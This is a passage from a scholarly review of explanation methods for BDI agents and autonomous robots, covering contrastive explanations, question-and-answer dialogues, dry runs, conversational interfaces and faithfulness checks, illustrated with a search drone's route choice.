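Other methods explain a choice by working out what the foil would have led to. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), the user's question becomes a constraint, such as "use the road". Planning software makes a new plan that obeys the constraint, and the user compares it with the original. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does something similar for a program that schedules nurses. The program incurs penalties for breaking rules,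 such as the minimum number of nurses on a shift. If taking a nurse off the night shift would leave it short-staffed, the program can give the shortage as its reason for assigning her. Neither system is a BDI agent, and a BDI agent would need some way to simulate the plan it did not choose. But for a supervisor considering whether to impose the road route, the likely consequences of taking the road would be more useful than being told only that the drone preferred the river.

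### When the supervisor does not name the foil

Many questions leave out the foil. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing at all.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans made by planning software in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. They classed 90% of the questions as contrastive, but the largest group, with 75 questions, contrasted an action only with its absence from the plan. Only 35 questions contrasted one action with another. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched or read about household robots. About 10% were why-questions, and 28% of those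 named an alternative. Participants rated why-questions second-lowest in importance among 12 categories. They gave the highest ratings to questions, many of them hypothetical, about how the robot would deal with possible problems and make sure its actions were correct.

People are fairly consistent in how they fill in a missing foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 participants 15 short stories, each ending in an action. One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. The other groups judged which alternative they had expected beforehand, which was most similar to what happened, and which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened predicted the choice of foil best (correlation 0.82), followed by similarity (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). Language models did less well on the same task, with GPT-5.2, the newest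 of the four tested, matching the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 stories. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot such questions.

If a question has no stated foil, Winikoff's method collects every valid foil, produces an answer for each, and combines the answers. The combined answer omits a factor only if every foil would remove it. A valid foil must lie under the same choice as the action, and both must be possible first steps of the options in that choice.

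For the drone, this does not shorten the explanation. The valid foils for flyRiver are flyRoad, returnToBase and askOperator. The last two branch off from flyRiver at the top of the tree, so contrasting flyRiver with either one requires all six factors, which make up the full explanation. The method is cautious in this case, but the supervisor gets the short answer only by naming flyRoad as the foil.

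When the battery falls to 38% during the sweep, a supervisor might well ask why the drone is sweeping instead of returning to base. The definition also excludes this question, because sweep is the second step of searchBySector and returnToBase is therefore not a valid foil for it. The exclusion is correct in a sense, since the program made no choice at that moment, but the supervisor still needs to know about the single battery check.

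### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated goal-plan trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and up to five children per node. Winikoff based these dimensions on the tree that Broekens and colleagues had used for a pancake-making cook. For every action in every tree, the program compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

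Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, so the reduction grew with the length of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system. These results cover only questions with a stated foil, not the combined answers to questions without one. Combined answers can be as long as the full explanation, as they are for the drone.

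### What people made of the answers

Shorter answers should be easier to take in, and Winikoff expected people to prefer them and to trust the system more. He tested this with an online survey that received 161 responses. He removed 30 because the participants failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer set of questions. This left 104 people, of whom 72 were under 35. The second filter removed about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, and it used their answers about trust, which was also one of the main outcomes.

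Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. Software had generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand. At the end, all three groups compared the full and contrastive versions for each scenario:

| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive version | Beliefs it left out | Preferred version |
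|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | It had not yet collected them | Contrastive |
| 2. Robot mixed by hand | It had no mixer | None | Contrastive |
| 3. Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready | Full |
| 4. Drone moved towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery was low; it had no new requests | Full |
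| 5. Drone gave supplies to a responder | It was with the responder and held the supplies, which were still undelivered | Its battery was not low; it had no new requests | No significant difference |
| 6. Drone moved towards the depot | It was not at the depot and did not have the supplies | The supplies were undelivered; its battery was not low; it had no new requests | No significant difference |

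In scenario 6 there was no overall preference because some people favoured the full explanation and others the contrastive one. When each group rated only the explanations it had seen, the groups did not differ significantly on perceived quality or on whether the level of detail was right. The contrastive group reported better understanding only in scenario 2 (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance given that six scenarios were tested separately.

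Trust showed a clearer pattern. These are the median scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Search-and-rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite order in two passages. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. People's trust in each system correlated moderately with their general trust in technology, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone.

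Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In scenarios 1 and 2, the contrastive group was more confident of this than the full-explanation group. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read full explanations were less confident than people who read none. The questionnaire codes yes, no and unsure as 1, 2 and 3, but the paper treats higher averages as greater confidence and does not mention recoding the answers. Winikoff probably did recode them, because otherwise the contrastive group's average of 2.85 would mean that nearly everyone in it was unsure whether a robot should fetch ingredients from a cupboard.

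Scenarios 3 and 4 are also the two in which people who saw both versions preferred the full explanation, even though it had lowered confidence in the group that received it. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off. The wording could also be part of the cause. "I want to cook pancakes, I want to make pancakes" is repetitive, and in scenarios 5 and 6 the full explanations mention guiding the responder when the request was to deliver supplies. An apparently wrong goal could reduce trust in the drone regardless of the explanation's length.

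None of the explanations in the study contained a valuing, so the study did not test answers like "I preferred the river to the road". The drone's contrastive answer depends on a valuing, and the earlier survey about the phone assistant SAM found that valuings contributed most to an explanation's popularity.

### A foil the supervisor never had in mind

The pancake example in scenario 3 shows how a contrastive answer can go wrong. The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing, which also requires the first side to be ready. The filter therefore removed the fact that the first side was ready and left only "I have a spatula". The explanation did not mention tossing, and someone wondering why the robot had flipped the pancake then instead of waiting would have learned nothing useful from it. Winikoff thinks this mismatch may explain the preference for the full version.

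Scenario 4 is more serious because it resembles a supervisor's problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder but flew towards a charging station. Most people would want to know why it was not guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the explanation used charging the battery as the foil. A low battery is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charger, so the filter removed it. The only remaining reason for flying to the station was that the drone was not there yet. This time the explanation included the foil, so a reader could at least see that it answered a different question.

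The same thing could happen with the search drone. Suppose the supervisor asks "why the river?" because they think the drone should have come home, but the software assumes they are asking why it didn't take the road. It replies that the river was clear and preferable, and doesn't mention the battery. If the battery sensor is faulty and the true charge is 30%, the supervisor loses a chance to notice that the drone's belief is wrong. Even when the software chooses the correct foil, its explanation leaves out beliefs that the two options share. A false belief about the battery would undermine both the river and road routes, but an explanation comparing them wouldn't mention it.

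Winikoff recommends letting the user specify the foil. The goal-plan tree already contains the alternatives, so a display could offer "the road", "returning to base" and "asking the operator" as buttons, though this would add a step. Repeating the foil in the answer would also let the supervisor catch a misunderstanding.

### Higher trust in a system that was always right

Both systems in Winikoff's study behaved correctly in every scenario, so the higher trust was deserved, but the study doesn't establish whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that was wrong. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is usually considered warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers test this by varying how trustworthy the system is and checking whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly. Winikoff's participants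 also had no chance to rely on a system or override it, since they only read about what the systems had done.

People may not notice on their own that a system is unreliable. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right.

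Buçinca and colleagues included wrong decisions when they tested contrastive explanations, though with an AI adviser and not a BDI agent. Their 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people, and most had help from the adviser, which was right about 71% of the time. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the advice. Others saw the advice contrasted with the exercise that most people would probably have picked, or with one picked at random. Participants who saw the contrast with the likely human choice learned more, getting 47% of later unaided choices right, against 39% for those who saw ordinary explanations. But both groups accepted wrong advice 58% of the time. One reason may be that whenever the adviser was wrong, its advice was contrasted with an even worse exercise.

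That reason does not apply to another group, who chose first and then read why the adviser's choice was better. The foil was their own choice, which could be right, yet they still accepted wrong advice 59% of the time. Earlier research had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this benefit disappeared because an explanation directed at a person's own choice is more persuasive. A supervisor who favours the road and asks "why the river instead of the road?" will get that kind of explanation.

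## Finding the source of a disagreement by question and answer

A supervisor who favours the road may have a good reason, such as having heard that the river has flooded. A single explanation from the drone, even a contrastive one, does not reflect what the supervisor knows. To find out why they disagree with the drone, the supervisor has to compare its reasons with their own, and people usually do this by talking. The explainer skips what the listener already knows, and the listener's questions show what is still unclear.

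Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, designed a formal question-and-answer dialogue to find the point at which two accounts of the same events diverge. The two parties may hold different beliefs, know of different plans, or rank the plans differently.

### Two traces and a set of permitted moves

The dialogue works on programs in a deliberately small language, SimpleBDI. A SimpleBDI plan has a condition, a list of changes to beliefs, at most one action, and a priority. In each cycle, the program selects the highest-priority plan whose condition holds, breaking ties at random. Programs store goals as beliefs and chain short plans to build long ones. Dennis and Oren argue that most programs in richer languages such as Jason could be translated into this form, but they concede that the results would be hard to present in a way that makes sense to users.

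Each party to the dialogue has a trace. The agent's trace records its beliefs, its selected plan and its action at each moment. The other party's trace is their idea of what should have happened. At the start, neither knows what is in the other's trace. Each keeps track of what the other affirms and denies, and finds a disagreement when one of these statements conflicts with their own trace.

The opening question is always about an action, because an observer can see nothing else. After that, each move has to respond to an earlier one:

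| Move | Permitted replies |
|---|---|
| Ask why an action happened | Deny that it happened, or name the plan that led to it |
| Ask why an action did not happen | Reply that it did, or ask why the other party expected it |
| Name a plan | Accept it, ask why the agent selected it, name a different plan, or reply that no such plan exists |
| Name a different plan | Any of the replies above except naming a third plan, or claim that one of the two plans takes precedence |
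| Ask why the agent selected a plan | State the beliefs that met its condition and how long each had held |
| State a belief | Accept it, ask where it came from, or reply that it did not hold |
| Ask why a belief held or did not hold | Cite the perception or the plan that added or removed it |

A perception ends a line of questioning because it comes from outside the program, which has no reasons to give for it.

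### The flooded river

Suppose the drone's camera software registered the river as clear at 11:40, and the drone began to fly along it at 12:05. The supervisor had heard at 11:55 that the river had flooded, and so expected the drone to take the road. Under Dennis and Oren's rules, the conversation could go as follows:

1. The supervisor asks why the drone flew along the river at 12:05.
2. The drone names its river plan.
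3. The supervisor asks why it selected that plan.
4. The drone gives the first part of the plan's condition, which is that it had a route to choose. The supervisor accepts this.
5. The drone gives the second part, which is that it had believed since 11:40 that the river was clear.
6. The supervisor replies that the river had not been clear since 11:55.
7. The drone asks why not.
8. The supervisor cites the flood report that arrived at 11:55.

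The supervisor and the drone now know that they disagree because the supervisor received a report that the drone did not. They also know that the drone's belief may have been true when it formed. If the supervisor had thought the river was already flooded at 11:40, they would have asked at step 6 where the belief came from. The drone would have cited its camera, giving the supervisor grounds to suspect the vision software.

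A disagreement can arise because the supervisor expects the drone to follow a plan it does not have. When the battery falls to 38% during the sweep, a supervisor who has misread the 40% rule may ask why the drone did not return to base. The drone asks why they expected it to. The supervisor names a plan for turning back below 40%, and the drone replies that it has no such plan. Winikoff's contrastive method excludes the supervisor's first question, but the dialogue can handle it because the supervisor states the rule they had in mind.

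In Dennis and Oren's example of a disagreement over how plans are ranked, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store. On a day when both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection, it starts with the barrels. The questioner thinks the walls should come first, and the dialogue ends when they say that the wall plan takes precedence. The program gives the two plans equal priority, so the robot had no reason to start with the barrels. Even if the program had ranked one plan higher, the dialogue would have ended at the ranking without explaining why the programmer chose it.

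Locating a disagreement does not settle who is right or what to do about it. Dennis and Oren treat the agent's trace as correct, so they regard a divergence as an error in the other party's assumptions. That is reasonable when the question is what the program did. But the drone's trace can accurately record a false belief, and in the flood example the supervisor is right about the river.

### What Dennis and Oren proved

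They proved that a party always has a permitted reply to any question or statement that is still open, and that every dialogue ends if the agent has a finite number of plans. Dialogues end because the answers keep leading back to earlier moments, and the trace has a first moment. In the worst case, a dialogue's length depends on the number of plans, the number of beliefs in each plan's condition, and how far back the trace goes.

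The main result is that if two traces contain different actions at the same moment, some permitted dialogue will end at a missing plan, a claim of precedence or a perception, and at least one party will be able to identify the disagreement. Not every permitted dialogue is guaranteed to get there, since the parties may spend time on matters they agree about. Dennis and Oren therefore added a strategy in which each party asks "why" only about things it disagrees with, and does so whenever possible. They proved that this strategy still always leaves a permitted reply.

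The strategy saves time, but a supervisor who follows it will never question a belief they share with the drone. If both wrongly believe that the battery is well charged, the conversation will not reveal the error. To check all of the drone's reasoning, a supervisor would have to ask "why" at every opportunity, which takes much longer.

The proofs also assume that both parties apply the program's rules without mistakes. A person may forget a belief or fail to notice an available plan, and Dennis and Oren leave such errors to future work. A dialogue may reveal only one of several disagreements, and the parties then have to update their views and start again.

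Two programs produced the sample dialogues without human participants, although one program was labelled "human". Dennis and Oren chose short, sensible examples from many dialogues, a lot of which contained digressions. A supervisor is also unlikely to have a complete trace in mind, with times and priorities. The proofs show that two programs can find where their traces diverge, but nobody has tested whether a person can do the same with a drone.

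### A "why did you do that?" button

*The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a tool closer to an ordinary user interface. The user asks why the agent performed an action, held a belief or had a goal, and can then click on parts of the answer to ask about them.

The prototype grew out of tools for finding errors in agent programs. A programmer normally pauses a program at a chosen point and runs it forwards from there, but a "why" question requires going backwards from something that has already happened. The program therefore has to keep a log. Recording the agent's entire state at every step would slow it down, so Koeman and colleagues record only the important events, with enough information to reconstruct the rest:

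- the creation of each intention, any change to it, and each occasion on which the agent selects it to work on;
- the set of applicable plans, the successful check of each one's condition, and the plan selected;
- each action;
- each change to the agent's beliefs and goals.

Every intention also has an identification number. An agent may work on several intentions in turn, so the event just before an action in the log may be unrelated to that action. The number lets the software follow a single intention back through the log.

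To explain flyRiver, the software would look back to when the same intention last acquired a plan containing that action, then find the check of that plan's condition and the event that triggered the plan. The answer would be roughly that the drone flew along the river because it selected a plan containing that action, and that it selected the plan because it had the goal of choosing a route and believed the river was clear. The answer stops there by default, but clicking on the belief would show that it came from a perception, and clicking on the goal would lead to searchBySector and its battery condition. The supervisor could therefore check the battery with one click, whereas a contrastive answer comparing the river with the road would leave it out.

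A dictionary written for each application turns the program's symbols into ordinary language. Koeman and colleagues also shortened the answers by not mentioning that the earlier steps of a plan had succeeded, since they thought users would not regard this as part of an explanation.

The prototype does not answer "why not" questions or explain why the agent selected one applicable plan over another, although the log lists the available plans. For example, a supervisor who asked about the river would not learn that the road was also open. Gwendolen, the language that Koeman and colleagues used, takes the first applicable plan in the program unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

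Koeman and colleagues tried the software on tutorial programs and on an agent that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, choosing its path according to the wind and the acceptable level of risk. The agent's developers thought the explanations would be useful to the people who would operate it, but the operators did not test them.

The questioner can also be another program. In AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues define one type of message for asking an agent why it did something and another for the reply. A supervisor's display could send such a question to the drone and show the answer.

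### Asking why the agent can't do something

Before imposing the road route, a supervisor may want to know whether the drone could take it. The supervisor cannot always tell from the log, because the drone may not have considered the road since conditions last changed. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a "dry run", in which the agent reasons about an instruction without carrying it out.

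Their paper describes a design that they had not yet built or tested. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and a separate component, the Explainer, answers questions about them. Both receive all information from the sensors and other parts of the robot. Parts of the robot may communicate directly to avoid delays, as long as they also send the same information to the agent and the Explainer.

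The worked example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the steel storage drums, and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. An inspector who wants to check that the rover will obey the distance rule asks why it can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The dry run has four steps:

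1. The Explainer identifies the plan for going to that waypoint.
2. It passes the instruction to the agent, which tries to select the plan.
3. The attempt fails, and the agent reports what prevented it.
4. The Explainer answers that, according to the rover's map, the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

An ordinary BDI agent would need to be modified to do a dry run, because its reasoning normally leads to action. The dry run would also have to leave the agent's real beliefs and intentions unchanged, or asking a question could change the robot's behaviour.

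A supervisor might ask the search drone "why can't you ask the operator?" and learn that the radio link is down. If they asked why it couldn't take the road, and the road was open, the dry run would succeed, showing that the plan was available. The plan might still be unsafe, because a dry run relies on the agent's current beliefs. For example, if the rover's map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may refuse a safe waypoint or accept a dangerous one.

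One refusal shows only that the rule applied in that situation. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that software can exhaustively check a Gwendolen program to prove that its decisions respect a given rule. Such a proof covers many more cases than an inspector could ask about, but a dry run gives the inspector a reason they can compare with the floor plan.

They also suggest a way to question a perception. Suppose the rover sees an obstacle on the way to waypoint B and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asked why, the rover could answer that its sensors had detected an obstacle and show an image of it. Dennis and Oren's dialogue would stop at the perception, but the image would let the operator check whether there really was an obstacle.

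### Chatting about underwater vehicles

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University have tested a conversational interface with professionals, though the test did not involve BDI agents. Their system, MIRIAM, answers questions about autonomous underwater vehicles that run Neptune, SeeByte's control software. MIRIAM adds a chat window to SeeByte's map display. An operator can ask where a vehicle is, how much of a survey it has completed, or why it is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM also sends some messages without being asked, such as low-battery warnings.

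MIRIAM has no beliefs and goals to look up, so its explanations come from a human expert. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They turned these comments into a decision tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM picks out the reasons in the tree that fit the vehicle's status and history. It labels each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low confidence.

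For example, a vehicle may spiral upwards to get a satellite position fix or to reach a safe depth for travelling. MIRIAM may at first give both reasons with medium confidence, then confirm one when more data arrives. This approach suits vehicles with slow and unreliable communications, and it works with any type of control software, including neural networks. However, MIRIAM infers the reason for a decision, whereas a BDI agent can look it up. Because MIRIAM states its confidence, the operator at least knows that the reason may be wrong.

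Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of explanation, which differed in how many reasons they gave and in how much detail. A brief reason might be that the vehicle was getting a position fix. The detailed version would add that it was doing so at the start of a survey to improve the quality of the data. The 21 participants all worked with underwater vehicles or their software. They were divided evenly among the three styles, and each watched three videos of an operator chatting with MIRIAM. After each video they rated, from 1 to 7, how far the explanations had helped them understand how the vehicles worked and what they were doing. They also rated whether the explanations were worth reading, and at the end they answered a questionnaire about trust. These are the average scores:

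| Style | How the vehicles work | What they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely reasons, in brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72% |
| All likely reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 77% |
| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68% |

Brief explanations with all the likely reasons scored significantly higher than the other two styles on both measures of understanding. The styles did not differ significantly in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that experts already knew the details and found them distracting. In one video, the most likely reason changed between the first and second answers. People who had seen only one reason gave lower ratings after that video, perhaps because MIRIAM's answers seemed inconsistent.

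The evidence is fairly weak. Each group had only seven people, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. No group watched the videos without explanations, so the study compares styles of explanation but cannot show how much any of them helped. A later paper, *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020), describes the improvement in operators' understanding as marginal.

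The result may also not hold over a longer period. By the third video, the group that saw a single detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this style of explanation might suit less urgent situations.

### When the supervisor is in a hurry

Question and answer may be too slow when a supervisor has only seconds to act. The conversation about the flooded river took eight steps, and the drone would have been flying along the river throughout. Typing questions also takes the supervisor's attention away from the video and the map.

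The studies of MIRIAM do not resolve this objection. In *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018), 16 people who worked on the SeeByte system followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with access to both the map display and the chat. The mission paused at eight points while the experimenter asked them a question, such as whether the vehicle had enough battery to reach its recovery point. On average they answered 85% correctly. Those who relied more on the chat tended to have better situation awareness, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for how readily each person thinks in diagrams. But everyone had the chat, so the study cannot show that the chat caused the better answers. It also cannot show whether people could use the chat while events continued, because the mission paused for each question.

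Conversation introduces its own errors. MIRIAM answered about 79% of all queries appropriately, or 86% excluding misspellings and questions on subjects it did not cover. One participant struggled to rephrase a question that MIRIAM had failed to interpret. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, participants reported information in ordinary language and then accepted or rejected the software's interpretation. The interpretation was right 92% of the time, and participants sometimes accepted it when it was wrong. A supervisor who tells a drone that the river has flooded could make the same mistake when confirming the drone's interpretation.

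The objection is strongest against holding the full dialogue during an emergency, but much supervision is slower. Robb and colleagues describe a mission with one underwater vehicle as normally sedate, which is why they sped it up. An inspector can question a rover before it enters the waste store, and a supervisor can go through a puzzling decision after the flight. If the drone can wait safely, such as by hovering, the supervisor can stop it before asking questions.

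When there is no time for that, the first answer has to be enough. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail in an emergency, and the underwater-vehicle experts' ratings also favour brief reasons. A good first answer could still say when the drone formed its belief, the detail that mattered most in the long conversation. If the display read "River clear, seen by camera at 11:40", a supervisor who knew about the 11:55 flood report could spot the problem without asking anything.

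## Whether the explanation is true to the system

The message "River clear, seen by camera at 11:40" can be an accurate report of why the drone took the river even if a cable hangs across the water. A supervisor who reads it has three separate things to judge:

| Question | What to compare | How the drone could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the real reasons? | The explanation with the agent's program and log | The display mentions good coverage of the search area, but the drone took the river only because that plan comes first in its program |
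| Are the beliefs true? | The beliefs with the world and with other reports | The camera software missed the cable |
| Was the decision good? | The decision with the alternatives and what is at stake | Every belief is true, but someone has found the missing person's car beside the road |

Whether an explanation is accurate, whether the agent's beliefs are true and whether its decision turns out well are separate questions. If the drone wrongly believes that the road is closed, it may follow the river and find the person there. The decision turns out well, but an accurate explanation of it includes the false belief.

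A faithful explanation cites what actually produced the decision, while a plausible one only has to sound right. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao et al., 2025) points out that the two aims often conflict, because the most reliable explanation of a program would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to follow might be a simplified and misleading description. The conflict is milder for a BDI agent, because its code already refers to beliefs and goals.

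### Testing an explanation against the program

One way to test whether a cited reason is real is to change it and see whether the decision changes. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) generate explanations that state which change would have led to a different decision. A behaviour tree is a common type of robot controller that runs through branching checks and actions in a fixed order. In their example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task instead of repeating the sequence. The robot explains that the user's frustration level was 0.8 and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. Anyone with a copy of the controller can set the level to 0.7 and check whether the robot repeats the sequence.

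The same test works on the drone's six-factor explanation for flying along the river. The beliefs that the battery was above 40% and that the river was clear pass, since changing either one would rule out the river route. The missing radio link may not pass, since restoring it might not change the route. A programmer could test the preference for the river over the road by swapping the order of the two plans. If the drone then takes the road, "I preferred the river" described only the order in which the program listed the plans.

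### A faithful report of a false belief

An explanation can pass this test even when it cites a false belief. Suppose the vision software, which the BDI layer cannot inspect, fails to detect the cable and reports "riverClear". In the standard BDI model, as Agiollo and Omicini describe it, a belief revision function checks that new perceptions do not logically conflict with existing beliefs. "riverClear" conflicts with none of them, so the agent accepts it and reasons correctly from it. The explanation is worded exactly as it would be if there were no cable, and it passes the test because the belief did produce the decision.

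Nothing in the BDI layer can reveal this error, but a faithful explanation at least shows which belief to check. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that fetches beer and orders more when the fridge is empty. They deliberately removed the line of code that updates the robot's belief about the fridge after a delivery, so the robot ordered the same beer again. The ordinary program output showed the second delivery but not the reason for it. Their log showed that the robot had selected a plan that applies only when there is no beer in the fridge. A programmer who knew that the beer had arrived could see at once that the belief was out of date. A plausible but invented explanation, such as "I ordered more because you like to have plenty", would have hidden the fault.

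The programmer in this example had information that the robot lacked. A supervisor may not know about the cable, and then needs evidence from outside the BDI layer. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the sensor image, but this helps only if the cable is visible in it and the supervisor looks for it.

### One explainer for each component

*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposes a way to trace a reason from one part of a system into another. It opens with an imagined accident in which a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why the car didn't stop, and the system replies that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks about the second reason and, after more questions, learns that the system gave priority to avoiding the cars behind and beside it because the image-processing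 software had not classified the pedestrian as human. The pedestrian was carrying packages that obscured them.

The car's ranking of harms was sound because it put pedestrians first, and its first answer was faithful. The error was a false classification, which a supervisor would uncover only by asking two or three more questions. It occurred in a component that works on quite different principles from the one that chose the manoeuvre.

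Winikoff's design gives every component its own explainer and its own "black box", a record of what that component did. A BDI component would explain itself by beliefs, desires and valuings. An explainer for vision software might highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the label. The user deals with a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers and filters out what the user already knows. Two features of the answers make the investigator's search possible:

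- The user can take an answer apart and ask about one piece of it.
- An answer can contain a reference to another component, so that a follow-up question goes to the right explainer.

Answers can also include a confidence level. For the drone, the BDI explainer's answer would be that the river was clear, with a reference to the camera. The camera's explainer might add a confidence level of about 75% and show the stretch of water that most affected the result.

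The highlighted picture needs its own test, because it can be as misleading as a sentence. Winikoff suggests that an explainer could present an image, and variants of it, to the component it explains. If the engineers cover the highlighted water and the software still reports a clear river with the same confidence, the highlighting was wrong. The engineers can also check the reference between components. If the camera's black box contains no "clear" label at 11:40, the belief came from somewhere else.

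The design is a proposal, and Winikoff lists problems that remain. Several components may share a decision. In the accident, the sensing component might have rejected braking because of the car behind, the rule component might have rejected a lane change, and the planner might have selected slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option left. It is unclear which explainer should answer "why didn't you stop?". Answering a "why not" question also requires a record of options that no component chose. Someone facing a lawsuit may have a motive to alter the black box, and Winikoff mentions separate hardware and encryption as protection. Even with all this in place, highlighting part of an image shows which part the vision software relied on, but not why the software classified it as clear water.

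### A BDI agent that overrules a learned driver

*ML-MAS* (2023) describes a working system that combines a pre-trained neural network with a BDI agent, tested in the driving simulator CARLA. The network does most of the driving. The agent, written in Jason, has seven plans for situations that such networks handle badly, including a cyclist about to cross and a traffic jam. At each step the network issues a command for the throttle, steering and brake, but if the conditions of one of the agent's plans hold, the agent's command replaces the network's.

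The agent's beliefs greatly simplify what the sensors record. A laser scanner produces more than 50,000 points at a time. The software discards those outside a box around the car, sorts the rest into six directions and keeps the two nearest in each, which leaves 12. The agent can therefore report that an obstacle is a certain distance ahead, but not that it is a cyclist. The agent receives the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so it avoids the perception errors that a real car would face.

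With the agent, collisions fell from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre. The system was designed to improve driving and does not generate explanations, but its design shows how much of its behaviour a BDI explanation could cover. The agent supplied 8.1% of the commands, and for those a log could record the plan and the beliefs that triggered it. The network supplied the rest. The agent's beliefs include the network's command but none of the reasons for it, so the most the agent could truthfully report is that none of its own plans took effect. A passenger could easily mistake this report for approval of the network's steering.

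Even when the agent itself gives a command, the reason for it can go out of date before the command finishes. When an obstacle is close, the agent orders hard braking for a number of simulation steps equal to three times the speed reading. During those steps the system consults neither the network nor the agent. At a reading of 10, the braking lasts 30 steps, or a second and a half of simulated time. "There is an obstacle close ahead" may therefore still be the true reason for the braking when the obstacle is no longer close.

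An engineer could test the claim that the car braked because the agent detected an obstacle by running the same situation without the agent's braking plan. If the network had also ordered hard braking, the car would have stopped anyway, even though the agent's command was the one that took effect in the original run.

### The same events for programmers, designers and users

A log that satisfies a programmer is of little use to a supervisor. Yan and colleagues propose to keep one log and derive three accounts from it, each in the vocabulary of its readers. In their example, the owner asks the household robot for a beer after reaching the daily limit:

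| Level | Readers | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmers | Reasoning cycle 11 starts; a message arrives; the interpreter creates a goal, lists the plan options, selects one and creates intention 59 |
| Design | Software designers | The robot adopts the goal that the owner has a beer; no plan is applicable; a new intention handles the failure with the plan "too_much_beer" |
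| Domain | Users and experts in the task | The owner asks for a beer; the robot finds that the daily limit rules it out; the robot refuses |

Each level has its own set of events, links between events that explain one another, and rules for building its events out of those one level down. For example, when the implementation log shows a new perception and then an added belief, the design account shows a single event, "new belief". Every event at a higher level must have at least one event beneath it. The links must also agree across levels:

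```
if    C explains E at the higher level,
and   c is an event beneath C, and e is an event beneath E,
then  c must be among the events that explain e
```

This condition can rule out a false account. Suppose the drone's domain-level account was that it chose the river because searching there gave better coverage of the search area. If the program never compared coverage, no event in the log would correspond to that reason, and the account would fail the condition.

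The prototype produces only the implementation and design levels. At the design level, it explains the robot's refusal by stating that an intention called int-62 was handling a failed goal with a plan called p__3. A similar explanation for the drone would not help anyone decide whether to stop it. A supervisor needs the domain level, which cannot be built from logs alone. People who know the task have to list the events that matter to users, decide which events explain which others, and match each one to a pattern of design-level events. In a short summary with the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave this level to future work.

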